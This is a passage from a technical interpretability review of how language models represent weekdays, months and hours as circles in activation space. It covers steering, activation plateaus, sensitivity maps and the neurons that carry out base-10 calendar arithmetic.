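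Results on two small language models were mixed. Each model was tested on four behaviours and four tones. The behaviour tests measured how far steering raised the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question, and another language model scored the tone tests. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But straight steering did better on four of the eight tests, including rudeness, where it raised the score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for curved steering. In Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering did better on six tests, tied on one and did worse on one.

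The better method for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, differed between the two models. In Llama, straight steering did slightly better, raising the probability by 21 points compared with 17 for curved steering. In Phi, curved steering raised it by 93 points and straight steering by only 2. On the artificial spheres, only curvature varied, and it predicted which method would do better. In real models, curvature is at most one of several factors that determine whether a curved path works better than a straight one.

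## Whether points between two weekdays mean anything

Steering from Monday to Tuesday along either the fitted curve or the straight line moves an activation through points that belong to neither day. For neighbouring days, the two paths hardly differ, and on the ideal circle their halfway points are both about 0.44 from either day. If the model doesn't use the points between the two days, following the curve there is no better than following the straight line.

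To treat the circle as continuous, Gupta and colleagues (October 2026) require that in-between activations occur naturally and affect the output as an in-between value would. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Their evidence is strongest for time of day and weakest for uncertainty between neighbouring days.

### The case for a continuous circle

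Time is continuous, so the model could place late Monday between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified day names. The early phrases lay towards the previous day and the late phrases towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They note that the days in their other plots sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours.

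This evidence consists only of plots. The authors didn't measure the shifts, compare them with those from phrases unrelated to time, or intervene on them. Layer 30 is also well past the point where changing the weekday token stops affecting the answer.

Theory doesn't settle whether points between two weekdays mean anything. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) assumes that a concept's values correspond continuously and one to one with directions in activation space, so the representation must have the same topology as the concept. "Time within the week" would then give a closed loop, while "day of the week" would give just seven points, and the model could be representing either concept. The paper also plots Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions and finds that both shapes bend out of the plane, so a flat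 arc may not be the right curve even if the representation is a loop.

Language models take discrete tokens as input, which favours treating the weekdays as seven separate points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that smooth interpolation makes sense between images but not between token embeddings, because words and word pieces are a finite set of separate items. Points can still form a circle without anything between them. For example, Karkada and colleagues explain the month circle by how often month names occur together, which requires only the twelve names.

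The names of days and months are at least regularly spaced. Štefánik and colleagues fitted their sine-wave probe to six of the seven days, then tested it on the seventh. Repeating this for each day, they recovered six of the seven in every model they tested, and 11 of the 12 months. The probe failed only on Monday and January, the first items in each list. When the researchers reversed the lists, it failed on Sunday and December instead, so they suspect that it fails on whichever item is numbered zero. As with the held-out numbers on the helix, the other values predict where a missing one lies. But each missing value had a name, so this doesn't show that the positions between names mean anything.

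### Steering around the circle

Gupta and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided questions about weekdays in their main test because a question whose answer must be a day might itself force the model into seven states. When answering such questions, Llama put 73.9% of its probability on day names, compared with 2.1% at the end of the sentences used in the main test.

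They fitted the same kind of closed spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but at the weekday token in layer 2. To steer, they subtracted the centroid of the sentence's own day from the activation and added a point on the curve, which preserved the activation's offset from its centroid. They then moved around the curve in equal steps and measured the output probabilities and the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

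The response changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave the smoother response that Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The contrast between slow and fast stretches grew from layer to layer, so it develops inside the network and not only in the final conversion to words.

The steps also appeared on the arithmetic questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. On these questions, steering the weekday token produced the correct answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, so the model was still using the day at the point where the researchers changed it.

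### Activation plateaus

Steps of this kind are common in language models. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, described them in GPT-2 small. They rotated an activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant, and the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They saw no such flat region when they started from a randomly generated vector. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

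Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in straight lines between the activations of prompts that differed only in their last word. The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". It changed at an almost even rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had none. The results were similar in several model families, with Gemma a notable exception.

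Explaining the steps between weekdays therefore doesn't require anything specific to circles. Although Monday and Tuesday are closely related words, these steps resemble the jump between "very" and "in" more than the even change between "mist" and "dust".

Plateaus also explain why it matters which layer is changed. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, the plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with more layers between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same with attention had little effect. A change at layer 28 of Llama passes through only about three more layers, so plateaus have few layers in which to form. A smooth response to such a change is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the days continuously.

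### Measuring sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity at individual points with the Jacobian J, a matrix of rates of change. For Llama, J is 4,096 by 4,096. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number at layer 28 changes with the j-th number at layer 2. A small displacement v at layer 2 changes layer 28 by approximately Jv, and the sensitivity in the direction of v is |Jv|/|v|, the length of Jv divided by the length of v.

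The Frobenius norm combines all directions into one number. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it satisfies

‖J‖² = |Jv₁|² + |Jv₂|² + … + |Jv₄₀₉₆|²

for any 4,096 perpendicular unit vectors. The researchers estimated it on a grid of 56 positions around the circle at each of 17 radii, from the centre out to 1.6. They also measured three particular directions. The table shows how many times as sensitive the model was between the days as at the days, on the fitted curve itself.

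| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios along the curve are mostly another measure of the steps, since the response is flat near each day and steep between days. They are good evidence that Llama and Mistral roughly round a position on the curve to the nearest day, with a much weaker effect in GPT-2 XL.

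The norm is closer to the test that found plateaus around real activations, because that test used random directions. Only one of the norm's 4,096 terms comes from the direction along the curve, so the norm mainly reflects changes unrelated to the day. By this measure, the regions between days differ from the days by 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL. Llama's ratios were similar on the arithmetic prompts, at 3.56 along the curve and 1.22 for the norm.

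This gap between measures is unsurprising because sensitivity varies greatly with direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that sensitivity differed by up to about 70 times between the most and least responsive directions. In six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, they found that changes along a direction for one concept, such as gender, left the plateau sooner than changes along a mixture of two.

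That could affect the comparison along the curve, because the curve changes direction. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, it points from Monday to Tuesday. At Monday, it points roughly from Sunday to Tuesday, which mixes the Sunday-to-Monday and Monday-to-Tuesday directions. The effect is probably far too small to matter. With the exponent of about 2.3 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone.

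On the grid, the seven regions of low sensitivity stretch outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel, with higher sensitivity between them. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that the answer depends much more on the angle than on the radius. It also means that the halfway points of the arc and the chord from Monday to Tuesday lie in the same kind of region, so the spline's exact shape matters little here.

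### Whether low sensitivity means natural

Inferring seven states from sensitivity assumes that natural activations lie where sensitivity is low. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) support this assumption in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took real activations, random activations and two kinds of synthetic activations built from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and moved each towards a random target. The real activations had the flattest plateaus, but the difference was one of degree, so low sensitivity may be typical of natural activations without being a reliable test for them.

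Gupta and colleagues cite Shinkle and Heimersheim for the claim that activations outside the natural range are more sensitive, but that post only raises the possibility that the sensitive boundaries between plateaus lie outside that range. Heimersheim and Mendel had also warned that plateaus might have a trivial explanation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the link between sensitivity and the natural range is unsettled, and that this limits what their sensitivity maps can show.

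The seven peaks could also arise because the vocabulary contains seven day names, whose logits change considerably under steering even when their probabilities are tiny. Removing 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output distribution reduced the overall signal substantially, but the seven peaks remained. Each day name responded mainly near its own day, and the tokens that most clearly peaked seven times per lap were not weekday words.

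This control shows that the day names in the output amplify the pattern but don't create it. It can't show whether the model distinguishes seven points in time or just seven words, because at layer 2 the activation at "Monday" has passed through only the first few layers, and only seven tokens can appear there. A fairer test of whether the concept itself has seven states would be to map the sensitivity at layer 10 or 12, where the model has done more processing but still uses the weekday token.

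### Time of day

The best evidence against continuity comes from Gupta and colleagues' clock-time sentences, such as "It was 7pm on Monday", and doesn't depend on plateaus. The weekday follows the time in these sentences, so its activation can reflect the time. However, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle, and the main direction for clock time was at 88° to that plane.

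The small remainder inside the plane behaved as Engels and colleagues had described. Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the angle changed evenly with time, 24 hours would span an average of 51.4°, or 2.1° per hour, so the largest shift would correspond to only about three hours.

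Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those caused by phrases about time. This undermines the evidence from the original plots, which had no such comparison. But it doesn't completely rule out that the angle encodes time of day, because the shifts for early and late hours went in consistent directions.

The researchers checked whether the angle affects what the model predicts about time. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities the model gave to 625 written forms of clock times. They then moved the weekday activation along the curve, up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. For comparison, they moved it equally far in two other directions, one random and one based on the difference between late and early sentences, with the part along the curve removed.

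Moving along the curve changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about 1.2 minutes), and moving along the random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The late–early direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the researchers moved along it. The test can therefore detect a representation of time at the weekday token, but that representation lies outside the circle, so Llama does not store the hour as the angle between two days.

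### Uncertainty between two days

Positions between Monday and Tuesday could instead mean "either Monday or Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues found that probability shifts smoothly between neighbouring days, which is consistent with this interpretation. Gupta and colleagues tested it with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For every pair of weekdays, they varied the wording from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to an even split, and recorded Llama's layer-28 activation at the full stop.

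As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the fitted circle's radius, and across all pairs it fell by 21% to 27%. The activations stayed about as close to a single day's spoke as before, at 0.22 of a day's spacing compared with 0.19. When the wording favoured the second day, most activations lay near that day's spoke instead and moved outwards as the wording became more certain.

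An average would hide this. If half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their centroid falls between the two, where there may be no activations. An analyst who took one centroid for all the evenly split sentences could mistake it for a representation of uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the two groups separately.

The pattern held for five other sets of wordings, but only for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. This is a serious gap, because the question is about the arc between neighbours. The arc from Monday to Wednesday passes through Tuesday, so there was less reason to expect uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday to follow it.

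Where the researchers read the activation also weakens the test. They had to read it after both days had appeared, but in web text they found that the circle shrinks after the weekday to roughly a tenth of its size at the weekday itself, and that the day is hard to recover there. Their short test sentences may preserve the day better, since they are mostly about the day, but a small circle makes it harder to tell a position on a spoke from one beside it.

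If the result holds, natural activations lie along the spokes, well inside the fitted curve, and few lie on the arcs between spokes. A straight line can then pass closer to natural activations than the curve does. For example, the midpoint of the chord from Monday to Wednesday is on Tuesday's spoke at radius 0.62, near the 0.56 of some of the confident sentences. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Tuesday is on no spoke. This comparison covers only the plane, and the rest of an interpolated activation would still be half Monday and half Wednesday.

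### Weekdays in web text

Time and uncertainty are only two guesses about what points between the days could mean. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle, then studied the other 32,799 in that plane, again at layer 28 of Llama.

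The arcs between neighbouring weekdays at first appear to be filled with activations. A single day's activations typically lay 0.65 of the circle's radius from their centroid, while neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 of the radius apart. If each day's activations formed a round, bell-shaped cloud, about a third of them would lie closer to another day's centroid than to their own.

Most of this scatter comes from the preceding text and affects all seven days alike. The researchers showed this by replacing the last word of each excerpt with each of the other weekdays, which gave seven versions of each excerpt. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. In the same idealised calculation, fewer than 1% of activations would now be closer to another day than to their own.

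Subtracting the average could have hidden a shift common to all the days, but not a rotation, because rotating evenly spaced points around a circle doesn't move their average. The clusters stayed aligned across contexts, so ordinary text moves the whole circle around the plane and stretches or shrinks it, but barely rotates it.

This test would miss one kind of in-between meaning. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night". Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect "night". If the model combines the two, it must do so at a later token, where the circle is much smaller. The explicit clock times avoid this problem because they come before the day.

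The shifts also show that an activation on the fitted curve isn't necessarily natural. The curve runs through averages over many contexts, while the seven days in any one context lie on a displaced copy of it. A point between Monday and Tuesday on the average curve could be an ordinary Monday in one context and an ordinary Tuesday in another. Judging whether an activation is natural therefore requires knowing its context as well as its position in the plane.

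This complicates the whole-plane swap. Swapping the plane between two prompts with the same wording puts the activation where the new day would naturally be. Between unrelated prompts, the swap also brings over the other context's shift. The two scatter figures imply shifts of about 0.6 of the radius, so the shifts in two unrelated excerpts would typically differ by almost 0.9 of the radius, nearly the distance between neighbouring days. The inserted point still comes from a real circle, but from the other context's. Adding a difference between centroids, as Gupta and colleagues did when steering, keeps the original context's shift.

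### Months, dates and other concepts

The October 2026 study covers only weekdays, and there seems to be no published reply or replication yet. The study points out that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and suggests testing colour, which varies continuously. It didn't test the word "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. That position has an obvious meaning, but "weekend" could be an eighth point rather than part of a continuous arc.

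Points between two months are more likely to mean something than points between two weekdays, because they could correspond to dates. Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI text-embedding model to convert each phrase from "1st January" to "31st December" into a vector. The vectors lay roughly around a loop, with the end of the year joining the beginning. However, an embedding model produces one vector for a whole phrase, so this doesn't show that a language model's activation at the word "January" moves along the circle of months as the date changes.

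This would be easy to check with dates such as "31st January", where the number comes before the month, so the activation at "January" can reflect it. If position on the circle tracks the date, the activations for 1st and 31st January should be almost 30° apart, with the 31st close to 1 February. If months behave like weekdays, the two activations should differ by only a few degrees, and an unrelated word before "January" should move the activation about as far.

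## Whether the model computes with the circle

A model could do calendar arithmetic by rotating around the circle, even if the positions between days mean nothing. But it could also read the starting day from the circle and then calculate in some other way.

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B does month arithmetic with ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition takes place on the circles for ordinary numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and not on the circle of twelve months.

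### Telling a sum from a month

Both methods give February, so a correct answer can't distinguish them. They differ in what the model holds just before it reaches the answer. On the month circle, 14 and 2 are the same point, but on most of the number circles they are different points:

| Circle | Sum of 2 | Sum of 14 | Sum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 12 | February | February | April |
| Period 2 | even | even | even |
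| Period 5 | remainder 2 | remainder 4 | remainder 4 |
| Period 10 | ends in 2 | ends in 4 | ends in 4 |
| Period 20 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The model's mistakes give a first hint about whether it computes with the circle. With offsets of up to one cycle (twelve months, for example), it correctly answered 92% of questions about weekdays, 82% about months and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock. It got all 66 month questions right when the answer came no later than December, but only about two thirds of the 78 that ran into the next year. If it rotated around the month circle, going past December should make no difference. For weekdays the gap was small, with 20 of 21 right when the answer fell within the same week and 25 of 28 when it ran into the next.

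This hint is weak because the errors depend on how the question is asked and scored. Haim and McNamee used Engels and colleagues' wording, counted only the twelve month names as possible answers, and measured 95% accuracy on months in a Llama model of the same version and size. That leaves little room for extra errors at the end of the year.

### Where the inputs meet

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to learn which subspaces to swap. They trained it separately for each task on 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and tested it on another 512. At the final token, the inputs are present just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer is present just after it. The table gives the IIA for the best subspace at each point:

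| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's text gives the IIA for the calendar inputs as above 95%, but it is slightly lower for the starting month and hour. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for weekdays and months, the most the researchers tried for those tasks, and up to 16 for hours and addition. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, so by then the model has largely combined the two inputs. In plain addition, the two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP.

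These swaps show where the calculation happens but not what kind of calculation it is. For example, moving the answer subspace from "three months after January" into "one month after July" should make the model output "April" whether the subspace holds a month or the number 4.

The calendar circle also appears late at the final token, where circular probes found it reliably only from layers 22 to 25. If the model rotated around this circle in layer 18, the circle should already have been present in that layer. However, the probes covered only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a small circle elsewhere in the activation.

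### Swapping between calendar questions and sums

The strongest evidence comes from swaps between tasks. The researchers combined the answer subspaces for months and for addition, then copied the part of the activation in this combined subspace from a month question into an addition prompt. If the model had computed 6 + 8 for "six months after August", it should answer 14 to the addition prompt, whatever numbers that prompt contained.

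At layer 18, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The swap never made a month name more likely. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. A subspace that held only a position on the month circle could not have produced this difference, because 3 and 15 are the same point on the circle.

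The swap could also reveal the correct sum when the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", it revealed 30, although the model had failed to answer June. Across wrongly answered month questions, 63% of swaps revealed a correct sum. Many of the model's calendar mistakes therefore seem to arise when it converts the sum to a month, not when it adds.

The researchers call the answers that were 100 too high an "echo". Copying from "six months after August" made both 14 and 114 more likely, and 114 was sometimes the more likely of the two. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small. This fits the circles, whose periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every one. In ordinary addition, something else must distinguish the two, perhaps the linear part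 of the helix.

Swaps in the other direction also worked. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". At layer 18, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months they did about as well as ordinary questions. Copying a sum into a month or weekday question didn't make the model output a number, so the later layers still converted the sum to a month or day.

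This evidence is strong for two reasons. The researchers trained each subspace on only one task, so training can't have forced the swaps between tasks to succeed. They also copied every value from a natural activation without rescaling it.

### The puzzle of the weekdays

Weekdays fit less well. Copying from a weekday question into an addition prompt produced a number four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The shift was the same for every sum, so the model still seemed to be adding. But steering gave the most consistent results when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

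The two schemes give Saturday, Sunday and the following Monday the same last digits. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. If Saturday is 0, then Sunday is 1 and Monday is 2. The weekday steering used only circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which represent just the last digit, so the schemes are compatible for these days. This doesn't explain why Monday would be 5, though. The researchers also chose both schemes after seeing the results, so the case for base-10 addition is weaker for weekdays than for months.

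### Steering with enlarged circles

The swaps show that calendar questions and additions share a number, but they don't show that circles encode it. To test that, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition alone, with one pair of directions for the sine and cosine at each period. The probes again showed circles of period 2, 5 and 10 when applied to calendar questions at layer 18.

The researchers then used the probes to write a new sum into the activation. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and turning each circle to the angle for 6 should change the answer from July to June. For weekdays, they changed the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. For months and hours, they also changed those with periods 20 and 50, and for addition they changed all of these and the circle with period 100. Averaged over prompts, the answers moved to the chosen targets in all four tasks, but only when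 the circles were enlarged tenfold.

Swapping one point on a circle for another moves the activation by at most two radii in that plane. This steering moves it by nine to eleven radii, and by nine even when the chosen sum is the one the activation already represents. The patched activation is therefore far from anything the model normally produces. The later layers also rescale each activation before using it, so enlarging the circles makes everything else in the activation relatively smaller.

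The experiment still shows that the angles change the answer from June to July, because the edits for the two months differ only in the angles for a given prompt. It doesn't show that the circles control the answer at their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's post about the study, calls its story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in a footnote. That is a fairer judgement than the post's conclusion that "the proof is in the steering".

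### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to individual neurons in the layer-18 MLP. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation, and they measured how much of that vector lay in the answer subspace for each task. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The same cut-off gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of these were among the 28 addition neurons.

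The neurons fall into groups that match the number circles. For example, the response of a neuron in the period-10 group repeats every ten numbers, and the neuron writes to the plane of the period-10 circle. For "four hours after 18:00", each group's outputs add up to a vector at roughly the angle for 22 on that group's circle.

Adding angles requires multiplication, which the neurons in Llama's MLPs can do. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a curved function, and multiplies the result by the other. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum appears to depend mostly on the starting hour and the other mostly on the offset. In one period-5 neuron, the first sum is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. For plain addition, both sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

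In Llama, these neurons are a good candidate for the angle-combining step of the Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

To find out how much the neurons matter, the researchers first set all 28 to zero, and then did the reverse, setting every other neuron in that MLP to zero. The calendar results are for offsets within one cycle, and the unaltered accuracies differ slightly from those above:

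| Task | Unaltered | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. The rest of the network was still running in both tests, so the tests don't show that 28 neurons are enough to add. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

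With the 28 neurons set to zero, the calendar scores are 37% to 51%, far below normal but well above chance, so other parts of the network must contribute. Those parts might also add in base 10, or they might work directly with the calendar circle. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the evidence supports the claim that base-10 addition is the main way the model gets the answer, but not that it is the only way.

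The neurons also mattered for reworded questions, but the model was much less reliable on some wordings. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right only 19% of the time. Keeping only the 28 neurons raised this to 27%. The evidence for the base-10 account therefore comes mainly from one wording of each task.

### What remains of the earlier results

Engels and colleagues describe the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". Their experiment at the day token supports the narrower claim that later layers read the starting day from the circle, since writing a new day onto it there changes the answer. Even base-10 addition needs a similar step, because the model has to identify the month as August before it can treat it as 8.

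The result doesn't show that the model does arithmetic modulo 7 or 12 on that circle, and Llama-3.1-8B does not. Engels and colleagues' sweep over the plane can't show it either. If the angle determines the starting day, adding one day to the duration should move every answer on by one, whether the model rotates a point or converts the day to a number and adds. Their experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so how those models calculate the answer is still an open question.

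Wurgaft and colleagues' work on curved paths is also compatible with base-10 addition. They steered the final token at layer 28, after the calendar circle has appeared at that token. Their curve describes how the model represents a finished answer, so it doesn't show how the model found it.

The model has a circle at the month token and another at the answer position, but in between it represents a sum such as 14, which has no place of its own on either circle. An analyst who saw only the two circles could easily assume that the model rotates one into the other. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns the sum into February. They also tested only forward offsets, not questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or how many months separate two dates.

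### Evidence from other models

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and caution that other models may work differently. The blog post *Algorithms in a real LLM*, which checks their finding, uses the same model. No published study seems to repeat the swaps between calendar questions and additions in another model. The closest evidence covers separate parts of the account.

An earlier paper, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), also linked days and months to numbers. It studied attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In Pythia-1.4B, a linear probe trained to read the last digit of ordinary numbers gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other items, including days, months and letters, without further training. The paper reports similar representations in other models, so a base-10 code shared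 by numbers and calendar words isn't unique to Llama-3.1-8B. But these heads only move one step forward, which a model could do without doing addition.

Haim and McNamee's steering experiments support the view that the inputs appear before the answer, for weekdays and clock times as well as months. Almost any method of calculation would produce this order, so it provides little evidence about base 10.

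The most direct comparison is a reason for caution. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compares plain arithmetic in Gemma 4 12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Writing a number onto the circles made it the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but in only about 5% in Gemma, which is chance. When DAS was run in both models, swapping only the 11 directions most closely aligned with the circles produced 84% of the full effect in Llama and 23% in Gemma.

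Yet from layer 35 of 48, Gemma's activations are arranged around a circle by the last digit of the result. This base-10 circle does little to control the answer, much like the month circle in Llama's late layers at the month token. One possible reason for the difference between the models is that Gemma outputs numbers one digit at a time, while Llama outputs each of these numbers as a single token, so they need different information just before they answer.

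Even in Llama, the directions that matter overlap only weakly with the planes of the circles. Juan and colleagues measured this overlap for the top 11 directions, where 100% would mean that they lay entirely within the planes. The average was 13% in Llama and 2.6% in Gemma. This may be part of why Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles so much, since an edit confined to those planes misses much of what a full swap changes.

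## What linear-only analyses get wrong and right

An analyst with only linear tools can find the weekday circle, swap one day for another and change the model's answer. Most mistakes come from using too few directions, or from treating a successful swap as proof of how the model works. The table lists wrong conclusions such an analyst might reach and shows whether each one is based on experiments or inferred from the ideal circle.

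| Tool | Possible wrong verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional probe or DAS | The days lie on a noisy line, or the model only partly stores the day here | Inferred |
| Difference of two centroids | The vector means "later" for every day | Success on single pairs demonstrated, failure as a general direction inferred |
| Swap of top principal components | The variable matters less than it does | Demonstrated for addition, reversed for some other tasks |
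| Mean ablation | The model ran with the day simply missing | Inferred |
| Straight-line interpolation | The values have no order | Jumps demonstrated, verdict inferred |

### One direction at a time

Suppose an analyst trains a linear probe to predict each day's number, from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, using only the two coordinates of the ideal circle. The best fit explains 66% of the variance. It predicts 2.0 for Monday, 0.8 for Tuesday, 1.2 for Wednesday, 3.0 for Thursday, 4.8 for Friday, 5.2 for Saturday and 4.0 for Sunday. These predictions are the circle projected onto one axis, which is why Monday comes out above Wednesday and Sunday below Friday. An analyst could mistake them for a noisy number line.

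On full activations, one can also make the opposite mistake of inferring a number line from a perfect linear fit. The seven day centroids can span six dimensions, and if they do, some direction puts them in perfect numerical order. Another direction would do the same for any other order of the days, so the fit is not evidence of a number line.

One-dimensional DAS has a similar problem. If the model answers with the day closest in angle and the swap copies only the first coordinate, the swap succeeds for 14 of the 42 ordered pairs of days, with two ties. It always works among Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and among Friday, Saturday and Sunday, but never between the two groups. An analyst would therefore report an IIA of 100% after testing only Tuesday to Thursday, but about a third after testing all seven days, and might conclude from the lower figure that the model keeps most of the information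 about the day somewhere else.

The difference between two centroids is more reliable if the analyst uses it only for the pair it came from. Haim and McNamee's month experiments show that such vectors shift the answer towards the intended month. It would be a mistake to read the vector from Monday to Tuesday as "one day later". On the ideal circle, adding it to Sunday or Tuesday also works, so a small test could seem to confirm this reading. An analyst who averaged the steps over all seven days would find that they cancel, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the order of the days. For integers, a general "larger" direction exists because the helix has a linear part.

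### Components, averages and straight lines

The directions in which activations vary most may not be the ones the model uses for the task. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the PCA swap did worse than the fitted helix on addition but better on three other tasks. An analyst who tried only one method would therefore have underestimated how much task-relevant information nine dimensions can carry on the tasks where the other did better.

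The result of a patch also depends on how many components are swapped. In Gupta and colleagues' clock-time sentences, the weekday circle lay in the second and third components, so swapping the top two would change the time of day and only one of the weekday's two coordinates. If the model then answered incorrectly, the analyst might blame the circular representation for an error caused by swapping too few components.

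When the prompts cover the days evenly, mean ablation replaces the activation with the centre of the circle. If accuracy falls, that is good evidence that the model was using the activation. But the centre is a specific point, and nobody has shown that the model treats it as "no day given". When Gupta and colleagues' sentences left the day uncertain, the activations moved only part of the way towards the centre. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from giving the model an unfamiliar activation.

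The centroids of the days lie in calendar order, and the model gives most of its leftover probability to neighbouring days. An analyst would therefore be wrong to conclude from the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues found along straight lines that the model treats the days as unordered labels. It may well be true that nothing meaningful lies between two neighbouring days, but a jump between distant days isn't evidence for it.

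### What a large enough subspace gets right

Linear methods can handle a circle despite these mistakes. Swapping the whole plane gives a point on the circle, and in Feucht and colleagues' experiments, DAS with eight dimensions swapped weekdays almost perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. They count Engels and colleagues' circles as multidimensional linear features.

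*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites the same weekday circle as an example of a non-linear representation. The two papers disagree only about what "linear" means, not about the activations.

DAS only swaps positions that real prompts produced, so a successful swap doesn't show whether the days form a circle. If the seven days were all equally far apart in six dimensions, swapping those six dimensions would work just as well. The size of the subspace gives only a hint. If swapping one dimension works badly and swapping two works well, the days don't lie on a single line, but two separate features could give the same result as a circle. The analyst has to plot the days inside the subspace to find the shape, and test points that aren't days to find out whether the shape matters.

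### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

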